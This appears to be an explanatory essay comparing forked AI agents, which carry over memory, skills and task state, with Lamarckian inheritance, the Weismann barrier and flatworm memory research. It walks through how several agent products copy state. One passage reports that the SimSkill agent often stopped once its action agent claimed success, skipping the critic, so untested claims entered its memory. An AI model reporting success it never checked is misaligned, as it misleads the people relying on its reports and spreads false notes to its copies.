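# Lamarckian inheritance in forked AI agents: passing on learned memories and skills

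## Acquired characteristics, the Weismann barrier and forked agents

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, with tools and stored state, to carry out a task over many steps. An operator can copy an agent partway through its work, along with the notes, skills and half-done tasks it has built up, so the copy starts from what its parent learned. Many writers call this Lamarckian inheritance, after the French zoologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck (1744–1829). The term refers to offspring inheriting what their parents acquired in life, which animal genetics largely rules out.

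An agent pulling sales figures from a company's database sends a query with the date written 05/12/2026, and the database returns an error. Spelling out the month produces another error, but 2026-12-05 works, so the agent adds a line to its notes saying that this database requires dates in year-month-day order. An engineer then copies the agent, including its notes, to work on a second region's accounts. The copy reads the line before its first query and avoids the mistake. A new agent started from the same model with an empty notes file might well have hit the same error and had to work out the format again. All three agents use the same model. In how they handle dates, the copy differs from the new agent only by the line the first agent wrote while working.

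The case is invented but ordinary. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a separate notes file for each skill, where it records things such as quirks of input format.

### Lamarck's two laws and Darwin's gemmules

Lamarck set out two laws in his *Philosophie zoologique* of 1809. Under the first, an animal that keeps using an organ gradually strengthens and enlarges it in proportion to how long it is used, while constant disuse weakens the organ until it disappears. Under the second, the young inherit these gains and losses, provided that both sexes have them, or at least the individuals that produce the young. In the stock example, an ancestor of the giraffe stretches for high leaves and lengthens its neck a little (first law), its calves are born with slightly longer necks (second law), and over many generations the neck reaches the length of a modern giraffe's.

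In *Lamarck's Two Legacies*, Lamm and Jablonka restate these as a law of biological plasticity and a law of phenotypic continuity, the phenotype being an organism's observable traits. Hardly anyone disputes a modest version of the first law, since muscles grow with exercise, but the second has long been contested.

The word "acquired" is also somewhat ambiguous. Lamm and Jablonka distinguish between a bone that has just shattered, a bone that has healed crooked, and a meerkat's skill in handling scorpions. The shattered bone isn't acquired in Lamarck's sense, because the animal did nothing to bring about its new shape. The healed bone is, because the body does the healing, and so is the meerkat's skill, because the animal learns it. The agent's date note looks most like the meerkat's skill, because the agent got it by trying things and reacting to the results.

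The idea that acquired characteristics can be inherited predates Lamarck, and most biologists of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, including Charles Darwin, took it for granted. According to Lamm and Jablonka, Lamarck went further by insisting that such inheritance could produce new species as well as changes within a species.

Darwin also tried to explain how acquired characteristics might be inherited. A blacksmith's arm thickens with years of hammering, but each of his children grows from a single fertilised egg, so something would have to carry information about the change from his arm to his sperm. In 1868 Darwin proposed a "provisional hypothesis" called pangenesis. According to this hypothesis, every part of the body casts off minute particles, or gemmules, which multiply and collect in the reproductive organs. In the offspring, each gemmule helps to build the part it came from.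 A part modified by use or a change in conditions casts off modified gemmules, so the offspring inherit the modification.

Darwin's scheme was perhaps too flexible. Breeders had docked the tails of dogs and horses for generations without producing tailless puppies or foals, which seems to contradict it. Darwin answered that gemmules from the intact tails of earlier ancestors were still multiplying and being inherited. He similarly argued that a new habit usually takes several generations to appear in the young because the modified gemmules must first outnumber the old ones. Between 1869 and 1871, his cousin Francis Galton transfused blood between rabbit breeds to look for gemmules and found no effect on the offspring. Darwin replied that he had never said the gemmules travelled in the blood.

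### Weismann's one-way flow

The German biologist August Weismann attacked the idea that acquired characteristics are inherited in a lecture in 1883. He divided an animal's cells into two groups. Germ cells give rise to eggs and sperm. Body cells, or somatic cells, make up everything else, from muscle to skin to brain, and die with the individual. In some insects, the future germ cells visibly separate from the rest at the very start of the egg's development.

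The Weismann barrier is the rule that, in animals, changes in body cells do not alter the hereditary information in egg and sperm cells. It follows from how cells descend from one another. A germ cell gives rise to a new body and to the germ cells inside that body, while a body cell gives rise only to more body cells. Hereditary information therefore passes from the germ line to each body and to the next generation's germ line, but not from the body back to the germ line. The body still has an indirect influence, since an animal that starves before reproducing does not pass on its germ cells, but its death or survival does not change the hereditary information in those cells.

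The philosopher Herbert Spencer, in *Counter Criticism*, used a blacksmith to explain the biologists' position, although he himself believed in the inheritance of acquired characters. A blacksmith's arm may owe its strength both to the build he was born with and to the big muscles and thickened bones he developed through daily labour. The biologists accepted that he could pass on the build, but not that he could pass on the effects of labour. A blacksmith's son may well have strong arms even if Weismann is right, because he can inherit the inborn build that perhaps made his father a good blacksmith.

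Weismann had three objections to the older view that acquired characteristics are inherited. First, he thought the evidence was poor. Darwin had cited a cow that lost a horn after an infection and then bore calves lacking a horn on the same side, but Weismann pointed out that the cow might have lost her horn because of an inborn defect, which she would pass on. Second, he thought the mechanism was not credible, because particles from every tissue would have to reach the germ cells and then line up in the order the embryo would need them. Third, he thought the hypothesis was unnecessary, because selection among inborn dispositions could explain the same facts.

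Weismann's best-known experiment is weaker than its reputation. He cut the tails off mice for five generations, and all 901 of the young had normal tails. This is decent evidence that offspring don't inherit mutilations, but it is little evidence against Lamarck, who was concerned with the effects of what animals do. A severed tail, like a shattered bone, is something that happens to an animal. The barrier won general acceptance anyway, helped by twentieth-century genetics.

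The Weismann barrier has limits. Weismann's distinction was about animals, and it doesn't hold for plants, which form their germ cells from ordinary growing tissue. Biologists also now accept some epigenetic inheritance, in which offspring receive changes in how genes are switched on or off without a change in the DNA sequence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inheritance Systems* (2012, revised April 2026), researchers have seen one kind of chemical mark on DNA pass between generations in single-celled organisms, plants and mammals. Biologists still disagree about how common and lasting such effects are and how much they matter for evolution, and the evidence in humans is very limited.

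### Natural selection and the Baldwin effect

Lamarckian inheritance is compatible with Darwin's theory of natural selection, though people often treat the two as alternatives. Darwin himself accepted the inheritance of acquired characteristics. Natural selection needs only three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin stated in general form: individuals vary, offspring tend to resemble their parents in the respects in which the parents vary, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Where all three hold, the variants that leave more offspring become more common.

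None of these conditions specifies where the variation comes from. The mid-twentieth-century consensus in biology, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Modern Synthesis, added that new hereditary variation arises without regard to whether it will help. Lamarckian inheritance contradicts this addition. The agent in the database case wrote its note because of the error, not at random.

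Lamarckian inheritance and selection can operate together, as they do in recent modelling. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) defines Lamarckian evolution in AI as the Darwinian process plus the inheritance of acquired improvements. Selection still changes the shares of competing lineages, but a badly adapted lineage can also learn and pass on what it has learned. Inheritance can also occur without selection. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which three lineages of language models each learned a new skill in every generation. Each child started from its parent's trained adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a base model, and so inherited acquired characters, which the paper says a weight file makes "trivial". No lineage died out or outbred another, so there was no natural selection among them.

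The Baldwin effect, described by the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin in 1896, is easy to confuse with Lamarckian inheritance. Suppose the climate changes and a species of bird can survive only by cracking a new kind of nut. No bird is born knowing how, but some can learn, and those live long enough to breed. Their chicks have to learn the skill for themselves. Over many generations, selection favours any mutation that makes the learning quicker or more reliable, and eventually some birds may hatch with most of the skill. A learned habit can therefore become hereditary without any bird passing on what it learned, because learning keeps the population alive and so changes which inherited variants succeed.

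Darwinian inheritance can produce results that look Lamarckian from outside, so the way to tell them apart is to check what the offspring receives. In *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments* (2026), a robot under Lamarckian inheritance receives the control parameters that its parent learned, while a robot under Darwinian inheritance receives the ones its parent started with. Learning might still influence evolution in the Darwinian case through the Baldwin effect, if robots that learn well are more likely to become parents. But each new robot would have to learn from the beginning.

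### The parts of an agent

To ask the same thing of a software agent, one has to know what there is to receive. Four parts matter here.

The frozen weights are the model's trained parameters, the very large set of numbers that determines how it responds to any input. They're "frozen" because they don't change while the agent is in use. According to *Memento-Skills* (2026), most developers deploy their agents with fixed parameters because continual retraining is costly and complex. If the weights can't change, all adaptation has to come through the input.

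Persistent memory is text or data that the agent writes during its work, stores outside its weights and reads again later. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes it as a loop of writing, managing and reading. The date note was written in the first step and read in the third. In the second, the agent could have merged it with other notes or deleted it.

A skill library is a stored set of reusable procedures or programs that an agent has written or collected. One forerunner named in *Learning on the Job* (2026) is Voyager, an agent that built up a library of executable skills while its model's weights stayed fixed. The literature draws the line between memory and skills in different places. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) treats them as separate layers outside the model. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) divides memory drawn from experience into three types: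 records of particular cases, general strategies, and skills. The database agent could store its discovery in any of these forms: as the log of the failed queries, as a rule to check date formats before querying, or as a small function that converts dates.

Task state is the record of an agent's work in progress at a given moment, including the conversation so far, the plan, open files and partial results. The agent would need this record to resume after an interruption. Some systems also use it to decide which stored experience to bring in. For example, the system in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) uses the current task state to choose when to use a skill and which one.

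It may seem odd that an agent can learn anything while its model stays the same. *Memento-Skills* has a formula that clears this up:

π(a | s, M) = Σ_c μ(c | s, M) × p(a | s, c)

The left side is the probability that the whole agent takes action *a* in situation *s*, given the current contents *M* of its memory. On the right, μ is the probability that the agent retrieves stored item *c*, and *p* is the probability that the frozen model takes the action when given *c*. The sum runs over everything in memory.

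In a hypothetical example, the model writes the date correctly 30% of the time when it has nothing relevant to read, and 98% of the time when it has read the note. If the agent retrieves the note nine times out of ten, its success rate rises from 30% to 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.30, or about 91%. Only *M* has changed, while the function *p* is the same as before. About seven of the missing nine points come from occasions when the agent has the note stored but fails to retrieve it.

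A fork is a new agent made by copying a running or saved agent together with its memory, skills and task state. A fresh instance is a new agent that starts from the same weights with empty memory. An agent and all the forks descended from it form a lineage. Software products use "fork" in somewhat narrower ways. In Anthropic's developer documentation, it means a new session that begins with a copy of an existing session's history and leaves the original unchanged. OpenHands' *Fork a Conversation*, a guide to an open-source toolkit for coding agents, describes a copy that keeps the full record of events and continues from where the original left off. A fork can inherit a partly finished task as well as memories and skills, so it inherits more than Lamarck proposed for animals.

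Three questions remain. The first is whether "Lamarckian" is the right word for a fork, since the copy receives the note but the weights, which at first seem to be the agent's germ line, stay unchanged. The second is whether this kind of inheritance makes a population of agents adapt faster than selection among fixed variants would, and by how much. The third is what its drawbacks are, because a fork receives its parent's notes whether or not they are true, and a true note may become false if the company changes its database.

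## How an agent acquires notes and skills, and what a fork copies

Before the date note in the database example could help a copy, the agent had to work out why its query failed, decide the lesson was worth keeping, and write it somewhere that would outlast the conversation. Some ways of copying an agent take its files but not its conversation, so the copy inherits finished notes but not hunches the agent was still testing, which exist only in the conversation.

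### Writing a memory

Three older systems introduced the main kinds of memory, and *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) still uses them as standard examples. Reflexion, from 2023, stored an agent's written critiques of its own attempts. ExpeL extracted general rules from the records of earlier tasks. Voyager built a library of code skills while exploring Minecraft.

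Newer agents tend to combine all three. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual path, in which an agent accumulates records of what happened and then distils them into facts and skills. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that follows this path, SimSkill, and documented it in detail in *SimSkill*. The agent runs inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and teaches itself to use SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. One of its later lessons, about traffic lights, shows the whole process.

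SimSkill sets its own tasks. Its curriculum agent, which is the language model with instructions to look for gaps in what the system can do, found that the skill library had traffic-light controllers that followed a preset plan and others that reacted to traffic, but none that used predicted arrivals. To fill this gap, an action agent read the most closely related stored skills, wrote a new controller and ran it in the simulator. An action agent can repair errors in its script up to five times before it has to report.

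The feedback came from a critic agent with separate instructions. The critic tries to reproduce the results, compares the report with the files, and looks for silent failures, such as a simulation that ran but produced an empty file. It rejected the first attempt partly because the action agent had tested its controller only with an arbitrary minimum green light of eight seconds. In most decisions the controller had switched as soon as this minimum allowed, so the results reflected the setting more than the prediction. A new action agent received the criticism, redid the experiment and passed. SimSkill allows three attempts per task, and each new action agent gets all the earlier criticism but not the line-by-line debugging.

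Next SimSkill had to decide what to keep. It reads the task, the report and the criticism, and leaves its skills and knowledge pages alone unless it finds something new and reusable. If it does, it looks for an existing item to amend before creating one, so that the library doesn't fill up with near-duplicates. Although the traffic-light study had not shown that prediction gives better results, SimSkill used it to create a new skill with three scripts and a page about when advance information helps. It also amended an older skill on comparing controllers, turning the critic's complaint about one experiment into a general rule to try the important settings over a range of values first.

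SimSkill stores its experience in three places. An archive holds every attempt, including rejected ones. The skill library is a set of folders, each containing a file of plain-language instructions and often some scripts. The knowledge pages are short articles, each covering one concept, with a summary, keywords and links to related pages and skills.

When a new task arrives, SimSkill compares it with the skills' descriptions and the pages' summaries and keywords. It picks at most ten items and opens an item's full text only if the task requires it, so the amount the model reads doesn't grow in proportion to the library. SimSkill doesn't normally open the archive. *Externalization in LLM Agents* describes the advantage of such a store as a change from recall to recognition, because the model only has to recognise a fact as relevant when it appears instead of reconstructing it from its weights.

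A failed task can still add to an agent's notes. In one episode, SimSkill started out believing that the simulator SUMO couldn't model a bike-sharing scheme with a limited number of bicycles. The action agent defended some version of this belief three times, and each time the critic found a way to make SUMO do what the agent had ruled out. SimSkill wrote no skill, because the premise was wrong, but it wrote a page on what SUMO can and can't do for bike sharing and corrected two older pages.

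SimSkill started with 5 skills and 10 pages. After running by itself for about 80 hours over five days, it had 150 skills and 153 pages. It had also revised skills 60 times and pages 201 times. The weights stayed the same throughout. The stored material later helped some models more than others on new tasks.

The loop can fail because its steps are written instructions, and a model may skip one. During development, SimSkill often stopped as soon as the action agent reported success, so the critic never ran and untested claims could get into memory. Liu and colleagues added reminders to the instructions. They also suggest having an ordinary program check for missing steps, especially with weaker models.

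### The agent's state as a tuple

Lin and colleagues have a compact way of writing down what such an agent consists of at step *t*:

θ_t = (M_t, C_t, T_t, W_t)

M_t is the model's weights, whereas M stood for memory in the *Memento-Skills* formula. C_t is the text that conditions the model, including its standing instructions and persistent memory. T_t is the set of tools and skills the agent can run. W_t is the architecture, the program that determines which component runs when, how the components communicate, and how the agent modifies itself.

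The agent then changes according to

θ_{t+1} = f(θ_t, τ_t, r_t)

where τ_t is the record of what the agent did and observed during the step, r_t is the feedback, and f is whatever procedure turns these into changes. In the database example, τ_t contains the three queries, r_t is two errors and a success, and f writes the note.

In principle all four parts of the tuple can change. Some systems train the model on data it has generated, which changes M, and some rewrite their own program, which changes W. With frozen weights and a fixed program, only the other two parts change in use:

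(M, C_t, T_t, W) → (M, C_{t+1}, T_{t+1}, W)

Lin and colleagues put text in C and executable code in T, so a SimSkill skill has its instructions in C and its scripts in T.

The tuple has no separate place for task state. During a job, the agent's conversation, plan and partial results belong to τ_t, and f hasn't yet turned them into anything lasting. A fork made at that point therefore needs copies of both θ_t and τ_t so far.

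One lesson that SimSkill learned was never saved outside τ. After the bike-sharing episode, it worked out a more general rule, that a feature missing from its memory may still exist in the simulator. For the rest of the session, it checked the documentation before building a task on the assumption that the simulator lacked a feature. But SimSkill has no way to save rules about how it chooses tasks, so this one lasted only as long as the session. Someone who copied its folders afterwards would have got every skill and page, but would have needed a copy of the session to get the rule.

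### Four ways to copy an agent

A fork is in principle an exact copy, but the products that fork agents leave some things out, often because two agents can't sensibly share them.

The simplest way to fork an agent is to branch its conversation, which takes one command in Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Work with sessions*, a saved session contains the prompt and every tool call, result and response. The copy therefore starts with the files its parent read and the decisions its parent made.

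A branch that runs in the same process keeps any permissions the user granted the agent for the rest of the session. If the user starts the branch as a separate process, Anthropic requires the user to approve them again. Commands already running in the background continue, but their output goes to the new branch instead of the parent.

Reopening a saved session after the program has closed loses a bit more. According to Anthropic, Claude Code doesn't rerun a tool that was interrupted, and an unfinished background command appears only as a note that it didn't finish.

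A transcript also leaves out the KV cache, where a model stores intermediate results for the text it has read so far. Huang and colleagues count this cache as internal memory, alongside the weights. No knowledge is lost by leaving it out, because the model can recompute the results from the transcript, though this takes time and money.

A branch can also be temporary. With a fork mode that Anthropic (2026) described in August, a user can give a copy of the agent one job that depends on everything discussed so far, and the copy returns its result to the parent's conversation.

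The second method is to take a snapshot of the machine the agent works on. A transcript may mention files, running programs and loaded data, but it doesn't contain them. E2B, a company that provides isolated virtual machines for agents, captures the machine's files and working memory. If the parent has spent an hour loading a large dataset, every copy starts with it loaded. According to E2B's *Sandbox snapshots*, the original pauses briefly during the capture and drops its live connections. E2B customers can take the snapshot and start as many copies as they want with a single command.

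Snapshots from another hosting company, Vercel, keep only the files. They leave out running programs, network connections and anything in working memory, so a copy made halfway through a long build can't continue from that point.

A snapshot of the machine may not include the agent's conversation, because the program that runs the agent's loop can run on a different computer. OpenAI's developer guide *Sandbox Agents* describes one record for the conversation, approvals and the agent's place in its work, and another for the saved files. The file snapshot skips any remote storage attached to the machine, and OpenAI advises developers not to save secrets or login tokens in the snapshot.

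Forking the whole agent requires copying both its files and its conversation history. Temporal, a company that makes software to keep long-running programs going, does this in a single operation. The operation pauses the parent, takes a snapshot of its files, and starts a new agent with the same conversation history, on a different provider's machines if the user prefers.

The third method is to copy a directory of notes and skills. Hermes Agent, made by Nous Research, keeps each agent's settings and data in a separate directory. Nous Research's *Profiles* describes an ordinary clone that receives the settings, the personality file, the skills and two files of curated memory, on the grounds that memory is part of an agent's identity. The clone inherits what its parent learned, but it starts with no conversations or scheduled jobs, so it is not a fork in the full sense.

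A fuller clone gets all the memories, but Nous Research still leaves some things out. If the clone received its parent's scheduled jobs, every job would run twice. If both used the same Telegram account, they would compete for incoming messages. Some logins depend on a token that works only once, so whichever agent renewed its login first would lock the other out. Ordinary API keys, the passwords that programs use with each other, don't have this problem, so the clone gets them. It doesn't get the parent's conversation history, partly because that can reach tens of gigabytes.

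After cloning, changes to one agent's notes don't reach the other. Nous Research warns users never to run two agents from one directory to share notes between them. Each agent would load the other's notes at the start of a session and add to them, until the notes no longer resembled anything the user had set up.

What an agent passes on can depend on who receives it. According to Nous Research's *Profile Distributions*, an agent published for other people to install includes its skills and settings, but no memories, conversations or keys. A user who exports the agent to a file instead can include its memories.

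The fourth method is to export the agent to a file, and the company Letta has designed a format for this that other software could also adopt. Letta's *Agent File (.af)* lists the file's contents, including the complete message history, the standing instructions, the source code of the tools, and the blocks of memory that the model always has in view. Letta blanks out secrets on export. The format doesn't yet support archival memory, a separate store outside the model's immediate view, so the file falls slightly short of Letta's description of it as holding all the state needed to re-create the same agent. If an agent had stored its date note in archival memory, the exported file would not include it.

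A fork often uses the same model without copying its weights. Letta's file gives the model's name, and Hermes Agent can leave downloaded weights out of a full clone because the clone can download them again.

### The database agent before and after copying

Suppose the engineer in the database example copies both the conversation and the machine. By then, the parent has collected the first region's figures for nine of the twelve months. Besides its note on dates, it has written a small script that converts the dates.

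| | Parent before the copy | Parent after the copy | Fork at its start | Fresh instance at its start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Shared model | Same model | Same model | Same model |
| Persistent memory | Date note | Date note | Date note | Empty |
| Skill library | Date-conversion script | Date-conversion script | Date-conversion script | Empty |
| Task state | Nine months of region one | Nine months of region one | Nine months of region one, plus an instruction to start on region two | Instruction to start on region two |
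| Database connection | Open | Dropped; has to reconnect | None; has to log in | None; has to log in |

The parent loses only its connection when it is copied. The fork starts well ahead of the fresh instance, but its conversation also contains nine months of figures for the wrong region, which it has to avoid mixing up with the new ones.

From then on, parent and fork learn separately. If the parent discovers the next day that the database lists amounts in thousands of dollars, it can add a second note, but the fork's memory doesn't change. The fork has to discover this itself unless there is some way to pass on lessons after the copy.

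### OurArk: descent, inheritance and learning

*Code Is the Body* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) proposes OurArk, an architecture for personal agents that separates copying an agent from passing on lessons later. OurArk divides an agent into a body and a private state. The body contains the code, prompts, tools, skills, policies and tests, all in a version-controlled repository. The private state contains memories, credentials, logs and queues. The language model is an outside service that the owner can replace.

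Descent copies the body once, to create a new agent. Zhao and Zhao write it as

descend(B, m) → (B_d, S_d)

where B is the parent's body, m is the mission the new agent receives, B_d is its body, and S_d is a new private state with none of the parent's memories. A program called Genesis carries this out. It notes the exact version of the parent, copies the body, puts in the new name and mission, and runs the tests that came with the parent's body. It completes the new agent only if the tests pass.

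Zhao and Zhao use "inheritance" only for changes that a descendant chooses to take from its direct parent after birth, while the ordinary word would also cover whatever passes to the new agent at birth. The descendant can ask its parent for recent changes, adapt one to its own body, test it and submit it to a human for approval. The parent can't push a change onto its descendants. Learning follows a similar procedure, but the source can be any trusted agent, related or not.

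Under these rules, the database agent's descendant would not receive the date note, because it is a memory and memories are private. It would receive the date-conversion script if the parent had added it to its body as a skill. The later discovery about thousands of dollars could reach the descendant through inheritance, and an unrelated agent through learning, but only if the parent had turned it into a skill or some other part of its body. Nous Research treats memory as part of the agent and copies it, while Zhao and Zhao treat it as belonging to one individual, so the same lesson can be inherited in one product but not in another.

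Zhao and Zhao have built one line of four agents, Lucy, Adam, Seth and Enoch, each descended from the one before. Adam added the means to inherit from a parent and learn from peers, Seth added task queues and scheduled jobs, and Enoch added a procedure for changing its own body under human review. The additions accumulate because Genesis copies the parent's body as it stands rather than starting from a standard template. But people helped design them, so the agents didn't acquire them purely through experience.

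The software passes its own tests, 29 for Genesis and 753 for Enoch. Most of these tests use simulated services. They show that the copying works, but they don't show whether descendants do better work than agents built from scratch. Zhao and Zhao haven't yet tried two descendants of the same parent, or run inheritance from start to finish, with a descendant finding a change in its parent, adapting it and adopting it.

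## Which way information flows between weights, memory and offspring

An animal's experience could change the hereditary material the animal started with, and the animal's offspring could inherit the effects of that experience. Biologists rarely need to separate these two possibilities, because a blacksmith's years of hammering could affect his child's inborn build only by changing the hereditary material he passes on. The Weismann barrier prevents that change, so the child doesn't inherit the effects of the hammering.

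An agent with frozen weights can pass what it learns to a fork through memory, but writing to memory doesn't change its weights. When the database agent writes the date note, its weights stay the same, and the fork reads the note before its first query.

Information flows from the weights into memory but not back, because the agent can write any number of notes without changing a parameter. The weights shape memory because the model decides which events to note and how to word them. Another model might have recorded the date error as a vague warning about the database. Memory then shapes behaviour, because the model reads its notes before it acts. That behaviour leads to new experiences and new notes, so an early note can influence later ones. The operator then copies the memory to the fork.

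An engineer could check this by starting two new agents at the end of that year, a fresh instance and a fork. The fresh instance would be as likely to get the date wrong as one started a year earlier, because the barrier keeps information in memory from reaching the weights. The fork would probably get the date right, because no barrier keeps the original agent's experience out of the memory that the fork copies.

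Whether agents have a Weismann barrier therefore depends on whether we mean their memory or their weights, although some of the literature gives the impression that they have none. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) calls them "Lamarckian machines" because an agent can write what it learns to storage and a new agent with the same configuration inherits it. Lin and colleagues also call memory inheritance Lamarckian, and add that it involves no recombination or dilution. A fork can get the whole notes file, whereas a child gets half of each parent's genes. Both descriptions are right about memory, provided that the new agent receives the storage, which a descendant in OurArk does not. Neither is true of the weights, which supply nearly all of the agent's abilities, including the ability to read its notes.

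The remaining barrier is also less secure than Weismann's. It exists only if nobody trains the model on the notes, and a developer who has both can do that at any time.

### Organisms without a separate germ line

Many organisms never set aside special cells for reproduction. Frozen Evolution's reference page *Weismann barrier* argues that Lamarckian mechanisms could work only in such organisms, and so can't be a major force in evolution generally.

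A single-celled organism has no body separate from its germ line. When it divides, each daughter receives part of the parent's structure as well as a copy of its DNA. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, biologists have used microsurgery to alter the cilia, or tiny hairs, that cover the pond organism *Paramecium*, and its offspring inherited the alterations. The change reaches the offspring without altering the DNA, just as a forked agent's memories reach its copies without altering the weights. This isn't inherited learning, though, because the surgeon, not the cell, made the change.

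Cells can also pass on which of their genes are active. If a gene's activity depends on a self-sustaining loop of molecules, and both daughter cells get some of those molecules, the loop can continue in each. In the early experiments, such states lasted for widely varying numbers of generations.

In many plants, genetic changes that arise during life can reach the offspring. An oak makes its flowers on shoots that have been growing for years, so a mutation in one shoot can end up in the acorns on that branch. But most such mutations are accidents, and a drought doesn't reliably cause the ones that would help an oak survive drought. For offspring to inherit useful lessons, the parent must also have some way to turn experience into useful changes, as an agent does when it writes a note.

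Neuhof, Levin and Rechavi (2016) argue in *Vertically- and horizontally-transmitted memories* that the Weismann barrier matters even for animals that reproduce without sex. In their view, the issue is both which cells contribute to the next generation and whether the body's life history makes a lasting change to those cells that alters the offspring.

Their main example is planarians, a group of flatworms that often reproduce by splitting in two. Each piece regrows what it lacks from stem cells called neoblasts, so the new worm starts from many cells instead of a single egg. Signals from the surrounding tissue influence what the stem cells build, so changes in the old body may carry over to the new one. It is also unclear which piece is the parent, as it is when an operator starts two agents from one snapshot.

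A planarian's brain is in its head, but a severed tail can grow a new head and brain. A researcher can therefore train a worm, cut off its head, and test whether the worm that regrows from the tail behaves as if it had been trained.

### Do flatworms remember after regrowing their heads?

In 1959 the American psychologist James McConnell and his colleagues reported that trained worms cut in two still showed signs of the training after they regrew, whether from heads or tails. McConnell usually trained the worms by pairing a light with an electric shock until they reacted to the light alone. He later fed ground-up trained worms to untrained ones and reported that some of the memory transferred. Other laboratories failed to repeat this, and critics said his experiments lacked proper controls. Even the basic training was open to doubt, because repeated shocks can make an animal jumpier in general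 without teaching it anything about a light. By the end of the 1970s most of the psychologists in the field had moved on.

Shomrat and Levin (2013), in *An Automated Training Paradigm Reveals Long-term Memory in Planaria*, revived the question without using shocks or human scorers. They kept some worms in rough-floored dishes for ten or eleven days and a control group in smooth ones, and fed both groups liver. They then tested each worm alone in a rough dish with a smear of liver under a bright light, which planarians normally avoid. A tracking system measured how long the worm took to spend three minutes in a row in the lit quarter. Worms from the rough dishes reached that mark sooner, even 12 to 15 days after training, which is long enough for a planarian to regrow a head.

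Shomrat and Levin then beheaded worms from both groups, cutting far enough back to remove the whole brain. When they tested the regrown worms 10 to 14 days later, the trained ones were slightly faster, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. They also gave regrown worms from both groups one refresher feeding session in the rough dish. Four days later, the trained worms were significantly faster (P = 0.027). This is evidence that trained worms relearn faster after regrowing their heads, but not that they remember without a refresher.

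This result is fragile. The P value is one-tailed, so it counts only differences in the predicted direction. Earlier work gave Shomrat and Levin grounds for a one-tailed test, but a two-tailed test would roughly double the P value to 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. A second measure, the number of worms that reached the target within eight minutes, gave stronger evidence, with a one-tailed P of 0.013. Hackenberg, in *The Worm that Wouldn't Die*, objects that the task was crude and that the study reported only group-level differences, so readers can't compare a worm's behaviour before and after the cut.

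In *Retention and Distribution of Dopamine-Dependent Reward Memory in Regenerating Planaria* (April 2026), Samuel, Hakes and colleagues trained worms that naturally preferred rough floors to prefer a smooth one, by pairing it with sugar water for half an hour a day over 12 days. They then cut six trained worms in two and let the pieces regrow for a week. Without a refresher, the worms that grew from tails, like those from heads, spent more time on the smooth side.

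The comparison group is a problem. Six other worms received the sugar together with a drug that blocks a dopamine receptor, which had kept worms from learning the new preference. After regrowing, these worms should have preferred the rough side. Samuel and colleagues write that most did, but their follow-up statistical tests on the same animals point to a preference for the smooth side. If the tests are right, regrown worms may like smooth floors whether or not they have learned to, and the main result might have nothing to do with memory. A group of regrown worms with no training would have helped, but the experiment didn't include one.

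Samuel and colleagues did include untrained worms in another test, which used freshly cut pieces. After half an hour, 27 of 30 trained pieces were on the smooth side, compared with 4 of 20 untrained ones. The 27 must have included at least 12 of the 15 trained tails, which had no brain. Samuel and colleagues treat this only as supporting evidence, because freshly cut pieces may be reacting to the injury.

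Kelso, Snyder and Gershman (2026), in *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms*, tested whether planarians can learn to associate light with shock. They followed a 1960s protocol as closely as they could. Trained worms gave about 1.4 more responses with each block of 25 trials in the original experiment, but 0.02 fewer in the new one. Kelso and colleagues had no more success with a newer protocol, a second species, ultraviolet light or automated video analysis. Two people scoring the same footage agreed on only 22% of the trials in which at least one of them saw a response. That is worrying for the older literature, which relied on scoring by eye.

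Kelso and colleagues' failure counts mainly against McConnell's line of work, because they didn't test memory after regrowth and used neither the rough-floor task nor Shomrat and Levin's species. Even there it isn't decisive, since an earlier review counted 36 successful uses of the light-and-shock method against seven published failures, and Kelso and colleagues say they can't explain the contrast. It is still an open question whether a flatworm's memory can survive the loss of its head.

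Even convincing evidence that a worm remembers its training after regrowing its head would not show that learning had changed its DNA. The tail keeps its own nerve cords and chemical state, and the new head grows onto them. Shomrat and Levin couldn't rule out that changes in nerves outside the brain contributed to their result. In that case, the lesson would have survived in the old tissue without any change to the worm's DNA.

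### Copying the organism or following its instructions

The writer George Dyson (1997), in *Darwin Among the Machines; or, the Origins of [Artificial] Life*, argues that evolution would be Lamarckian if organisms copied themselves, or made even a rough likeness of themselves without a separate set of inherited instructions. He draws on a distinction made by his father, the physicist Freeman Dyson, between replication, which makes an exact copy, and reproduction, which makes a similar one. Genes replicate, but organisms reproduce. A hen's cells copy her genes, and a chick develops from those and the rooster's.

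Suppose a homeowner asks a builder for a second house just like the first. If the builder works from the architect's drawings, the new house will lack the shelves the owner has put up since moving in. If he copies the house itself, the new house will have the shelves, and perhaps also the crack in the kitchen wall.

Dyson speculates that early life worked in the second way for millions of years, before molecules that could copy themselves exactly took over reproduction. If so, Lamarckian evolution came before the separation between genes and bodies. His speculation depends on his father's hypothesis that life began twice, once with metabolism and once with replication, which Dyson says may or may not be right.

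In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could reproduce from instructions. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explains that he considered self-replication alone trivial, because crystals can do it. He wanted to know how complex a machine must be before it can evolve. According to *From Idea to Reality*, he also wanted machines that could do useful tasks besides reproducing, and that could take on more complex tasks over the generations.

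His answer was a machine that carries a description of itself, often pictured as a tape, and uses it twice. A constructor follows the description as instructions and builds a new machine. A copier then duplicates the description without interpreting it, and the new machine receives the duplicate. This creates a Weismann barrier, because offspring inherit only changes to the tape. If the parent bends one of its arms, its offspring will still have straight arms, because the tape still describes straight ones.

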